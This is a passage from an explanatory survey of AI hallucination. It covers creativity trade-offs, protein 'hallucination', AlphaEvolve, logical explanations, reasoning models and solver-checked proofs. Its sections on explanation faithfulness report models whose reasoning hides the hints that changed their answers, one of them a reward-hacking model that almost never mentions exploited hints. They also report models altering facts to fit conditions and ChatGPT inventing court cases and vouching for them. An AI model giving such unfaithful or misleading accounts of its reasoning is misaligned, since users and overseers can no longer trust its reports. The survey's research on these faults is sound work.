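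The researchers tested divergent creativity, the ability to produce varied and unusual ideas. In programming tasks, they measured the share of techniques in the model's program that didn't appear in about 30 human solutions to the same problem. A program with five techniques, one of them new, scores 0.2. In stories, they measured how rarely the model repeated short sequences of words. The table gives the approximate range of changes relative to the same models without the method.

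| Method | New techniques in programs | Varied wording in stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | −3% to +12.5% | +2% to +8% |
| DoLa | −2.5% to +3%, mostly negative | −8% to −2% |
| Retrieval | −5% to +3% | Not tested |

Convergent creativity, which for programs means working correctly within the given constraints, hardly changed. So a model can check its own drafts without its output becoming less varied, and making a model cautious, as Altman described, is only one way to reduce error. The evidence is limited, though, because Banerjee and colleagues didn't measure how many false statements each method removed. Their score for new techniques also counts programs that don't work.

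The best evidence for a shared mechanism comes from experiments on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B by Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*. They replaced the output of one small part of the network at a time with its average value, so that the part no longer responded to the particular text, and recorded how much the creativity scores of the model's stories fell. They then disabled each of the ten parts whose replacement lowered the scores most while the model answered factual questions. Several of these changes improved accuracy clearly more than disabling randomly chosen parts, 200 of which were tested for comparison.

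They also took the average internal state of the model while it wrote creative stories and subtracted the average for ordinary stories. Adding this difference to the model's state made stories more surprising and factual answers less accurate, and subtracting it did the reverse. The direction of this difference closely resembled the one that separates wrong answers from correct ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation).

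This is causal evidence, but it may concern predictability more than invention. The creative prompts told the model to avoid the obvious plot. For example, a story using the words "petrol", "diesel" and "pump" should not be about filling up a car. A direction obtained this way could partly represent avoiding the most likely continuation. The most likely answer to a factual question is often right, so avoiding it would lower accuracy. The control is also less reassuring because an unrelated direction for positive and negative film reviews had a similarity of −0.46 with the creativity direction in Qwen.

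Glazer and colleagues conclude that reducing hallucination through these parts will make a model somewhat less creative. That seems right if the change is always on. But a developer could apply it only when a user asks for facts, and Glazer and colleagues suggest designs that separate factual and creative modes. They did not test encoder-decoder models.

### Invented descriptions of molecules

In *Can Hallucinations Help?*, Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025) claimed that false text can improve scientific predictions. They gave language models molecules in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule's structure as a line of characters, and asked for descriptions in plain English. Most descriptions agreed poorly with reference descriptions. The researchers then added the models' descriptions to prompts that asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the molecule inhibits HIV.

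They compared the invented descriptions with no description and with true facts from PubChem, a public chemical database. The table shows the average AUROC over five collections of molecules, in per cent, where 50 is chance.

| Model making the prediction | No description | True facts from PubChem | Description invented by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 61.2 | 60.7 | 52.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7 | 64.1 | 55.9 |
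| Ministral-8B | 56.6 | 62.3 | 59.4 |
| Falcon3-Mamba-7B | 44.1 | 45.5 | 53.7 |
| ChemLLM-7B | 46.3 | 54.7 | 51.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.0 | 65.0 | 54.6 |
| GPT-4o | 49.9 | 56.1 | 55.3 |

Six of the seven models did better with GPT-4o's descriptions than with no description, but six of the seven also did better with true facts than with GPT-4o's descriptions. The exception, Falcon3-Mamba, reached only 53.7, which is close to chance.

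Llama-3.1-8B improved the most in the study, from 41.7 to 57.5 with descriptions by Llama-3. But 41.7 is worse than chance, and swapping the model's yes and no answers would have given 58.3 without any description. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the invented text contributed chemical knowledge.

A more useful control would have been irrelevant text of the same length, or the same descriptions with the false statements corrected. The main comparisons include neither, so they can't separate the effect of falsehood from the effects of extra text or of the true statements mixed in with the false ones. The results at different temperatures also count against falsehood as the cause. Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions became less accurate at higher temperatures, but the prediction scores varied by less than three points, with no steady trend.

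Yuan and colleagues also collected 18,872 cases in which an invented description made Falcon3-Mamba more confident in the correct answer than any comparison prompt did. About 85% of the errors in these descriptions concerned the molecule's structure. That percentage would be informative only if such errors were less common in the descriptions that didn't help.

Unlike in most uses of a chatbot, the invented text in this experiment was only an intermediate step, and the researchers could compare the final prediction with a known laboratory result.

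### Protein "hallucinations" and laboratory tests

Protein designers use the word "hallucination" for deliberate invention. A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually folds into a particular shape, and designers want new chains that fold reliably. Anishchenko, Pellock and colleagues (2021), in *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination*, took the name from image programs such as Google's DeepDream, which change a picture until a network recognises a face in it. Their network, trRosetta, predicts how far apart the amino acids in a chain will be after it folds.

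They started with a random chain of 100 amino acids. For such a chain, the network's prediction is blurred, because it gives many different distances some probability. A program then replaced one amino acid at random and ran the prediction again. It generally kept the replacement if the prediction became sharper, and occasionally kept a worse one to avoid getting stuck. The measure of sharpness was the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

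D = ∑ p × ln(p ÷ q)

where p is the predicted probability of a distance and q is its background probability for proteins in general. With only two possible distances, each with a background probability of 0.5, a prediction of 0.5 and 0.5 gives D = 0. A prediction of 0.9 and 0.1 gives D = 0.37. After about 20,000 steps, the predictions were usually at least as sharp as those for natural proteins.

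The method produced 2,000 designs with little resemblance to known protein sequences. "These new proteins are just what a computer dreams up," Anishchenko said in the Institute for Protein Design's *Deep learning dreams up new protein structures* (2021). A sharp prediction from the network does not prove that a real protein will fold as designed, so the researchers ordered genes for 129 designs and had bacteria make the proteins. After purification, 27 were single molecules or small clusters, and further measurements agreed with their designed shapes. The detailed structures of three, which the team determined, closely matched the designs.

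About four in five of the tested designs failed at this stage, although a separate physics-based computer simulation had predicted the intended shape for 82 of the 129. The failures did little harm because nobody had to rely on an untested design. A follow-up paper, *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies* (Wicky, Milles and colleagues, 2022), confirmed ten larger designs made of several identical chains. Computer checks can reduce the laboratory work. In *Hallucination of closed repeat proteins containing central pockets*, about 74% of roughly 28,000 ring-like designs passed three programs' tests for folding.

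The protein method differs from text generation in other ways besides its final test. A language model writes each token once, while the protein program revises a whole chain thousands of times to improve a score. More importantly, a new chain of amino acids isn't a statement about the existing world, so although it may fail to fold, it can't be false like a wrong opening date for a swimming pool. The success of protein "hallucination" is therefore little evidence about whether a chatbot's false statements are valuable.

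### Programs that can be run and scored

Language models can take part in the same kind of search if they write something that a computer can test. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, does this with programs. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores solutions. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the loop that follows:

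1. The system takes earlier programs from its database and asks a language model to propose changes.
2. It compiles and runs the changed programs.
3. The evaluator scores the results.
4. The best correct programs go back into the database, which also keeps some variety so that the search doesn't settle too early on one idea.

*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) shows what the loop can achieve. Multiplying two n × n tables of numbers by the school method takes about n³ multiplications. Better methods need about n^ω. Mathematicians don't know the exact value of ω, but they can prove upper bounds on it. AlphaEvolve rewrote a program that searches for such bounds. Each version ran for about five hours on one graphics processor and returned a bound, and lower bounds scored better. A new version could start from the best solution its parent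 program had found.

A low score could still have come from rounding errors, so the researchers converted the final solution into exact fractions and recalculated everything, rounding each logarithm in the direction that could not improve the result. The proof of the improved bound doesn't depend on trusting the language model, and it would be just as good if most of the model's proposals had been useless.

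Suppose a model makes 1,000 proposals and only 10 are valid. A perfect test keeps only those 10. A test that also accepts 1% of the invalid proposals lets through about 10 of them, so about half of what it keeps is wrong. The test serves the same purpose as the labelled invalid examples that make breadth and validity compatible in Kalavasis and colleagues' theorem.

*Large solution-free sets via combinatorial degenerations* (2026) independently verified every example it used from its searches with Google's AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source program of the same kind, matched or surpassed AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

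It can also be hard to write a test that rewards the right thing. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months refining their goals and scoring rules before they got valid solutions. *On the number of symmetric chain decompositions of the minuscule lattices* (2026) reports that the system was sensitive to the scoring rule on a counting problem, and that earlier work had given better bounds in one of the two cases studied. For larger instances, the search ran out of computing power, and its results suggested that the true number might be falling. Each result was only a lower bound on the count, so a reader could draw a false conclusion from the pattern even if every bound was correct.

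### Where only sources can decide

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) states that this approach works only in fields that have evaluators. Computer programs, algorithms and circuit designs qualify, as do mathematical proofs that a proof checker can read. Protein designs also qualify, although testing them requires a laboratory. Other scientific ideas may take years of experiments to test, so a model can produce them much faster than anyone can find out which are right. In fiction, there may be nothing to verify, and the test that matters is the reader's judgement.

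Most biography, news and history is different because it describes events that nobody can rerun. If a model adds that the Canal Street pool opened in 1974, no program can test the date the way AlphaEvolve tests a new algorithm, so somebody has to look it up. Records can be wrong, and several may have copied the same mistake.

A system can still add information to a news summary, but only information that somebody has recorded or that follows from what they recorded. This is a much narrower kind of novelty than a new protein or algorithm. Sources can also rule out a claim without establishing the right one. A 1975 photograph of people swimming in the pool would prove that it didn't open in 1991, but 1974 would be only one of several possible years.

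## Explanations written by the model before or with its answer

An added date is easier to check if the system states its source. Some researchers go further and propose that a system should give a logical explanation for every answer. Coppola (2024) makes the strongest claim for this idea in *Logical Discrete Graphical Models Must Supplement Large Language Models for Information Synthesis*. Coppola argues that a model that can explain why it gives an answer always has a basis for it, so it "cannot hallucinate" if its explanations are sensible.

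### What it means to have a basis

Coppola proposes treating question answering as theorem proving. The system stores facts and rules, such as "if x likes y and y likes x, then x and y are dating", and learns from text how strongly each rule holds. To answer a question, it translates the question into logical form, finds facts and rules that lead to an answer, and translates the result back into ordinary language. Each answer has a chain of reasons and a probability.

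If hallucination means unsupported content, the argument is true almost by definition, since content with a sensible explanation is supported. But Coppola assumes that the explanations are sensible and does not test this. A conclusion can have a basis and still be wrong, because the system would learn its rules from ordinary text, which contains mistakes. Coppola also accepts that some questions about the past, such as whether Julius Caesar really escaped from a pirate ship, have no certain answer.

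The demand for a basis combines three separate demands:

- Existence: the system writes something that has the form of a reason.
- Validity: the answer follows from the stated premises.
- Faithfulness: the explanation reflects what actually led the model to its answer.

Summary C, for example, gave 1991 as the year the Canal Street pool opened. The explanation "because the town needed a pool" exists, but it is not valid, since a need doesn't determine a date. The explanation "the town's records give 1991, and the records are correct" is valid. It would be unfaithful if the model had guessed the year and cited the records afterwards, and its first premise would be false if the records give 1974. The main weakness of the proposal is that an explanation can exist, be valid and be faithful even if its premises are false.

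In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) also distinguish between checking an explanation's statements and testing whether the explanation influenced the answer. An explanation can pass either one of these tests and fail the other.

### Training a model to give reasons

The easiest requirement to meet is that the model produces an explanation at all. In *WT5?!* (2020), Narang, Roberts and colleagues trained Google's encoder-decoder model T5 to give a reason with each answer. They added the word "explain" to the input and a human-written reason to the target output, and kept the loss and training procedure the same. For a film review that complained about the acting, the target was "negative explanation: the acting was terrible".

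They used four collections of examples with human explanations, ranging from 1,600 film reviews to more than half a million pairs of sentences. They showed 100 explanations from each collection to five raters and counted an explanation as good if most raters agreed that it supported the answer. The table gives results in per cent for the version with 11 billion parameters.

| Task | Score for answers | Model's explanations rated good | Human explanations rated good |
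|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 92.3 | 90 | 78 |
| Multiple-choice questions about everyday life | 82.7 | 30 | 16 |
| Is a film review positive or negative? | 99.0 | 94 | 99 |
| Is a proposed answer about a passage correct? | 86.6 | 50 | 51 |

(The last answer score is an F1 score, which combines wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers. The others are simple accuracy.)

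The human explanations for the everyday questions did badly because many were nonsense. One gave "health complications" as the reason people fill a printer with ink. Yet when the researchers kept only 100 of these explanations for training, the model's explanations were about as good as before. A pre-trained model evidently needs few examples to learn the form of an explanation.

Some of the model's reasons were true but incomplete. A version trained to explain on a different task answered that one can get a bass fiddle at a music store, and gave the reason "A bass fiddle is an instrument". The answer follows only if the reader adds that music stores sell instruments.

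WT5 writes its answer before its explanation, so the written explanation can't have influenced the answer. The explanation could still accurately describe what influenced the answer, but the training rewards only similarity to human explanations. Narang and colleagues acknowledge that the model might "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

### Proofs from stated rules

Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, aimed for logically valid explanations. They trained T5 to read facts and rules in simple English, judge whether a statement is true, and write a proof. In one example, the facts are that Charlie is blue and big. The rules are that blue people are kind, kind people are young, and people who are both big and young are quiet. The model concludes that Charlie is kind, therefore young, and therefore quiet.

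A program generated the training data, including every correct proof, so the researchers could check proofs automatically. A proof counted as correct only if it exactly matched one of the known proofs. Each of the main collections contains about 100,000 questions, and the hardest questions need five steps.

One version of ProofWriter writes the whole proof at once. Another derives a single conclusion, adds it to the facts, and repeats this until nothing new follows. The table compares the two versions on questions that need five steps, after training on proofs of up to three steps. Statements in this test could be true, false or unknown.

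| Version | Correct answers | Correct proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole proof at once | 93.7% | 35.1% |
| One step at a time | 98.8% | 86.4% |

The version that wrote whole proofs usually got the answer right even when its proof was wrong, so it can't have depended on the proof to find the answer. Anyone who judged its proofs by its answers would have trusted the proofs far too much. The other version reaches its answer through the steps it shows, so Tafjord and colleagues call its proofs faithful. This is true of the sequence of steps, but the network that takes each step is as opaque as any other.

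Tafjord and colleagues also trained a model to find a missing fact that would make an unprovable statement provable. In about 94% of cases, it listed all such facts and no others. A similar method could help with the date in summary B by identifying which record an editor has to find before printing "1974", but it could not establish what that record contains.

These puzzles avoid the question of truth, because the facts are true by stipulation. Nothing outside the puzzle could show that Charlie isn't blue.

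### Trees of supporting statements

*Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) came closer to using real knowledge with EntailmentBank, a collection of 1,840 school science questions, each with its correct answer and a tree explaining it. Each tree combines general facts into intermediate conclusions that lead to the answer. The average tree has 7.6 statements and 3.2 steps. Three annotators built the trees, and the whole collection took about 600 hours of work.

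The researchers trained T5 on 1,313 of the trees and tested it on 340 others. The model always received the question and the correct answer, and had to build the tree linking the facts to the answer.

| Facts given to the model | Trees without any error |
|---|---|
| Only the facts needed | 35.3% |
| The same facts mixed with irrelevant ones | 25.6% |
| Facts that a search program found in a large collection | 2.9% |

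The automatic marking wrongly rejected valid trees that were arranged differently. When people judged 50 trees from the easiest task, they accepted 58%. In the hardest task, the search program found only 66% of the necessary facts, so most trees could not be complete.

Dalvi and colleagues also examined 100 single steps from imperfect trees. Thirty were valid and another 13 were nearly valid. In 47% of the faulty steps, the conclusion didn't follow from the premises, and in 41% it merely repeated one of them. Repeating a premise is logically harmless, but it makes an explanation look more thorough than it is.

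Every tree in the collection supports a correct answer, so the scores don't show whether the model would also build a convincing tree for a wrong answer. A safeguard against hallucination would have to find no basis for false answers.

### One false premise

Suppose a system adds an opening date to its summary of the Harrowfield news item and supports it with a tree:

- Premise 1: The pool opened in the year of the 800th anniversary of the town's charter.
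- Premise 2: The town received its charter in 1174.
- Premise 3: An 800th anniversary falls 800 years after the event.
- From premises 2 and 3: The 800th anniversary of the charter was in 1974.
- From this and premise 1: The pool opened in 1974.

If premise 2 gives the year as 1191 instead, both steps are still valid, but the tree leads to 1991, the false date in summary C. A program that checks only whether each step follows from the ones before it will accept both trees.

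The risk grows with the number of premises. An EntailmentBank tree uses about four on average. If each of four premises independently has a 95% chance of being true, there is only an 81% chance that all four are true. Models that write their own premises add to the risk. When Dalvi and colleagues had a model generate whole trees without any supplied facts, only about 35% of a sample were valid and informative. They noted that such a model can produce false or nonsensical facts, and suggested checking the facts separately.

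The tree is still useful to an editor because it replaces an unexplained date with a specific claim about a medieval charter, which the editor could confirm or refute at a local archive.

### Whether reasoning first reduces false answers

Developers now train many models to write a chain of reasoning before they answer. The answer then depends on both the question and the reasoning, so good reasoning could make the answer more accurate. This works for facts that a model can derive, such as the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but there is less reason to expect it to help with facts the model has to recall, such as an opening date.

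Results from 2025 were mixed. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) notes that, on factual questions, DeepSeek reported improvement with DeepSeek-R1, while OpenAI reported more hallucination with o3. The paper's own tests suggest that the training method matters, since hallucination increased after reinforcement learning alone and after training only on another model's reasoning. According to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, training on worked examples followed by reinforcement learning can reduce hallucination.

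Results were less favourable for long answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) found that two reasoning models made more false claims than their ordinary counterparts on all six tests. Of QwQ-32B's claims, 38.3% were correct, compared with 51.4% for Qwen 2.5 32B. QwQ also gave more detail, which may explain part of the difference, but DeepSeek-R1 gave less detail than DeepSeek-V3 and still hallucinated more.

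These comparisons can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in their training data and rewards. Yu and colleagues looked for a study in which a single change, with everything else equal, made a model better at reasoning and less reliable on facts. They found none among 58 candidates. They point out that this leaves open whether reasoning makes models less reliable on facts.

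Some models let the user switch reasoning on and off, which allows a fairer test. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) compared the two modes in Qwen3 models on trivia questions. Reasoning sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, often when the model seemed to have the fact but with low confidence. The paper's explanation is that "longer thinking does not create new evidence", though it can add confusion between similar names.

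Reasoning helped the same family of models on a different task. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) tested Qwen3 models on finding and correcting false statements in texts, and they were more accurate with reasoning on. In one of the two test sets, they also gave fewer uncertain verdicts, which is an advantage only if the verdicts they gave instead are right. Reasoning may help more with checking a finished text than with recalling a fact, because the text supplies names and dates that the model can check against one another.

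The effect of more reasoning is also mixed. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models at the limits of their knowledge, found higher hallucination rates in reasoning models than in other models. But OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at medium reasoning effort than at low effort. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes how a model can misstate a fact while reasoning even though it states the fact correctly elsewhere. Such errors remain common in better models, while errors from missing knowledge become rarer.

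Reasoning can also change the kind of error a model makes. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash to recommend computer science articles that met strict conditions. Without reasoning, 66 to 75% of the recommendations broke a condition, but the details were mostly accurate. With reasoning, 13 to 26% broke a condition, but the models altered facts about real articles to make them seem to fit, and invented more articles. Readers may find an altered detail about a real article harder to notice than a plainly broken condition.

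The best models of late 2026 answer many more questions correctly, but extra reasoning adds little. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first, answering 77%, 78% and 79% of questions correctly at three increasing levels of effort. Its net score, which subtracts points for wrong answers but not for abstentions, was 64, 65 and 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model answered about 12 or 13% of questions wrongly at each level.

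The same test measures hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate, at 4%, so when it didn't answer correctly, it almost always abstained or gave a partial answer. A small model, LFM3-1.7B, had the third lowest, at 8%. A low rate therefore doesn't require much knowledge, and it may depend more on training a model to abstain than on how long it reasons. The published figures don't compare the same model with reasoning on and off, so they can't show which matters more.

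### Contradictory explanations

Before reasoning models existed, researchers already doubted that such explanations were faithful. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues wrote in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) that language models' explanations are fluent but often "entirely fabricated", and that a model asked to explain again gives a different explanation.

Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, searched for contradictions systematically. Their sequence-to-sequence model read a premise and a hypothesis, explained how the two were related, and then judged whether the premise implied the hypothesis, contradicted it or did neither. The search had three steps:

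1. Turn one of the model's explanations into a contradictory one, for example by deleting "not".
2. Use a second network, trained in the reverse direction, to write a new hypothesis that might elicit the contradictory explanation.
3. Give the new hypothesis to the original model, with the same premise, and check whether it writes exactly that explanation.

One premise described a man snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the model wrote that snowboarding is done outside. When the hypothesis was "The guy is outside", it wrote that snowboarding is not done outside and labeled the pair a contradiction.

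Starting from 9,824 test examples, the search found 540 different pairs of contradictory explanations. The researchers read 100 of them and judged 82% of the new hypotheses realistic, which suggests about 443 usable pairs, or 4.5% of the examples. The number of contradictions could be higher, since the search was simple and accepted only exact matches. But the researchers found none in three attempts to look for them by hand.

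Camburu and colleagues add that a contradiction doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful. A model might detect a dog in a picture when answering one question and miss it when answering another, and each explanation could accurately reflect what the model detected. An explanation can also determine the answer and still be false. In their own model, a separate network chose the verdict from the explanation alone, so the false explanation that snowboarding is not done outside determined the verdict.

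### Hints that the explanation leaves out

A more direct test gives the model a reason to change its answer and checks whether the explanation mentions that reason. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, recounts the two best-known experiments. In one, from 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to reasoning problems, such as an answer supposedly suggested by an expert. The models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, but their explanations gave other reasons and didn't mention the suggestion.

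In 2025 Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so length is not a sign that reasoning includes everything that influenced the answer. In another experiment, a model that had learned to exploit hints through reinforcement learning mentioned them in less than 2% of cases.

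Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 answers across all models. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the lowest and highest rates. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

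The final answer often omits influences that the reasoning mentions. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which these models had followed a misleading hint. In more than half of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the final answer did not, so a service that hides the reasoning also hides most of these mentions. In 11.8%, neither mentioned it. The figures depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. When Young applied three classification methods to the same cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

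Zaman and Srivastava (*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, 2025) object that an explanation which omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because no short text can list everything that influenced a network. In their tests of three small models, at least 80% of explanations failed to mention the hint that had changed the answer. When they replaced the reasoning in these cases with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one. The reasoning had therefore contributed to those answers, even though it did not mention the hint.

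They also sampled many explanations for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k would mention the hint. If c of n explanations mention it, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 mentions among 10 explanations and k = 3, it is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the estimate for Google's Gemma 3 4B came close to 0.9 for 16 explanations. It stayed below 0.5 for two Llama models, and it hardly rose for any model when the hint was hidden in the formatting.

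Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. The distinction is fair, but it may not reassure a user, who usually reads one explanation, not 16. If explanations were equally likely to mention the hint on every question, a 0.9 chance that at least one of 16 mentions it would mean that only about 13% of single explanations do.

How faithful the reasoning is also depends on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. It can also be "performative", when the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. Reasoning may be less faithful on multiple-choice questions that contain hints, because the model can copy the suggested letter without reasoning.

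There is still little public information about how faithful the leading commercial models' explanations are. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found in November that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results, but they measure faithfulness and report it in different ways.

One response is to build systems whose output has to depend on readable steps. Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, gives the example of a program that handles refund requests. It would calculate the refund in a step where staff can inspect and correct the amount, and all later steps would use the corrected figure. The refund step would be faithful by design, but someone would still have to notice that the amount was wrong. Yang admits that nobody has a system of symbols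 broad enough to provide such steps for every subject a language model covers.

### Whether such text is an explanation at all

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, rejects the word "explanation" for what a chatbot writes when asked to justify an answer. The program predicts more tokens without consulting any record of the training data or internal activity that produced the answer, so it cannot report them. Asking for the answer and the reason in one prompt makes no difference in principle. Sarkar calls the resulting texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe.

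This describes WT5 well, as it does a chatbot that defends something it wrote earlier. It is too sweeping for systems in which the explanation comes first and determines the answer, such as the step-by-step version of ProofWriter. Reasoning models fall in between, because how much their text influences the answer varies with the task.

Sarkar's example of the harm is a group of New York lawyers who filed invented court cases that ChatGPT had supplied. When one of them asked whether a case was real, ChatGPT said it was and gave as its basis that legal databases such as Westlaw contained it.

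But the same example suggests a reply to Sarkar, which is that people can check an argument without knowing what produced it, just as mathematicians can check a proof without asking how its author thought of it. A Westlaw search would have exposed the invention within minutes, regardless of how ChatGPT came to mention Westlaw. Sarkar partly accepts this, agreeing that when a system writes a spreadsheet formula, users need to know what the formula does far more than how the network produced it. Sarkar also counts references to web pages as true explanations, because they rely on an authority outside the model.

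The reply is strongest for deductive arguments, where true premises and valid steps guarantee a true conclusion, whatever the explanation leaves out. Many everyday explanations rely on weighing evidence instead, so an omission can matter a great deal. A medical note might support a suspected ulcer with the patient's burning pain and daily ibuprofen, but leave out a symptom that suggests a heart problem. A doctor who checked every statement in the note would find no errors. If the model had settled on an ulcer because the prompt suggested one, a faithful explanation would have given the doctor a reason to look for what was missing.

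## Explanations that a computer program can check

A doctor can check the reasoning behind a diagnosis for gaps. A computer program can do part of this work by testing whether the conclusion follows from the premises. But someone first has to translate the explanation from ordinary language into a logical language the program can process, a step called formalisation.

### The procedure, with an example

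A typical system works in three stages:

1. A language model translates the premises and the proposed conclusion into formulas.
2. A solver, which is a program that searches for proofs, tries to derive the conclusion from the premises, and then tries to derive its opposite. The answer is "true" if the first attempt succeeds, "false" if the second does, and "unknown" if neither does.
3. If the solver can't read a formula or can't find an expected proof, the system returns the error message to the model, which tries again.

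A proof checker such as Lean receives a complete proof and accepts it only if every step follows by stated rules, so it does not have to search for one.

Suppose a parent asks whether Leo may swim at a pool with two rules:

- Children under eight may swim only if an adult is with them.
- Nobody may swim without a ticket.

Leo is under eight and is with his mother, but he has no ticket. In the formulas below, ∧ means "and", → means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". The first two lines apply to every person x.

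- UnderEight(x) ∧ MaySwim(x) → WithAdult(x)
- MaySwim(x) → HasTicket(x)
- UnderEight(Leo), WithAdult(Leo), ¬HasTicket(Leo)

To prove that Leo may not swim, the solver assumes that he may. The second rule then implies that he has a ticket, which contradicts the facts, so the assumption is false.

Now suppose the model misreads "only if" as "if" and translates the first rule as

UnderEight(x) ∧ WithAdult(x) → MaySwim(x)

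Leo is under eight and has an adult with him, so "Leo may swim" follows in one valid step. The solver finds a proof, so it returns no error message, and the parent gets the wrong answer with a correct derivation.

The mistranslated formulas also imply both that Leo has a ticket and that he doesn't. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the solver could also prove that Leo owns the pool. A system can check for this problem by having the solver try to derive a contradiction from the premises. But if the rules had not mentioned tickets, the mistranslated formulas would have been consistent and passed this check, and the system would have answered "yes" when the correct answer was "unknown".

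### Translating whole problems or single steps

Two systems from 2023 established the method. Logic-LM, by Liangming Pan and colleagues, translates a problem into the input language of one of several solvers and can use the solver's error messages to correct the translation. LINC, by Theo Olausson and colleagues, has a model translate the problem several times, runs a prover on each version and takes the majority answer. Both translate the whole problem at once, so a single faulty formula can ruin the result.

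*Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) checks an explanation one step at a time instead. A language model first writes a proof in plain English, names the premises behind each step, and gives a verdict of true, false or uncertain. The system then translates each step separately, and a prover tests whether it follows from the premises named for it. If the verdict was "uncertain", the prover tries to settle the question from the original premises and the steps that passed. Otherwise, the system keeps the model's verdict.

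They compared this hybrid with the older systems, using the same five language models for each. FOLIO contains problems written by experts in fairly natural English, and ProofWriter contains puzzles like the one about Charlie, who is blue and big. The ProverQA problems take six to nine steps to solve. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| Method | FOLIO (182 problems) | ProofWriter (225) | ProverQA (210) |
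|---|---|---|---|
| Model reasons in ordinary language | 80.9 | 87.0 | 65.0 |
| Logic-LM | 83.1 | 81.6 | 73.9 |
| LINC | 78.0 | 96.4 | 64.8 |
| One translation of the whole problem | 77.5 | 97.2 | 71.5 |
| Hybrid | 88.4 | 96.8 | 78.8 |

Translating the whole problem worked very well for ProofWriter's simple, uniform sentences, but it did worse than using no logic program on FOLIO's more natural language. Logic-LM's scores should be read with some caution, because Canoğlu and Qara switched off its repair loop and let the model answer by ordinary reasoning when the translation failed.

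The systems also differed in how often they produced a translation that a solver could use. Logic-LM did so less often than LINC on FOLIO and ProofWriter. But LINC's low score on ProverQA shows that a usable translation can still be wrong. In the hybrid, the models proposed an average of 4.4 steps per problem. The prover confirmed 93% of all steps, but only 85% of those on FOLIO.

Some of the rejected steps look reasonable. One model concluded that Beijing is not in southern China from the premise that it is in northern China. The prover rejected this because no premise rules out a city being in both. Van Deemter's example of the Italian and Norwegian restaurants raises the same issue of how much background knowledge an inference may use. A prover requires the system to write down the missing premise, so a reader can object to it, but doesn't settle how much background knowledge is acceptable.

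Most of the hybrid's answers do not depend on a proof, because the prover decides only the cases that the model left uncertain. When Canoğlu and Qara also used the prover to check the model's 2,500 definite verdicts, it proved 2,412, contradicted 13 and could neither prove nor disprove the other 75. Seven of the 13 contradicted verdicts had been correct.

### Proofs from contradictory premises

In the cases that the models had left uncertain, the prover gave 378 answers, of which 326 were correct and 52 wrong. Canoğlu and Qara found that 41 of the wrong answers and 28 of the correct ones came from premises that contradicted each other after translation, as in the example of Leo. The premises of these 69 proofs, 18% of the total, would have supported any conclusion.

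A common cause was the phrase "either … or". In one problem, everyone who either thinks outside the box or brings joy to adults can express themselves. The phrase was meant to exclude people who do both, but the translation included them. Michelle thinks outside the box but can't express herself, so the translated premises were contradictory, and the prover used the contradiction to "prove" that she is creative. Under the intended reading, she also brings joy to adults, and the premises imply that she is not creative.

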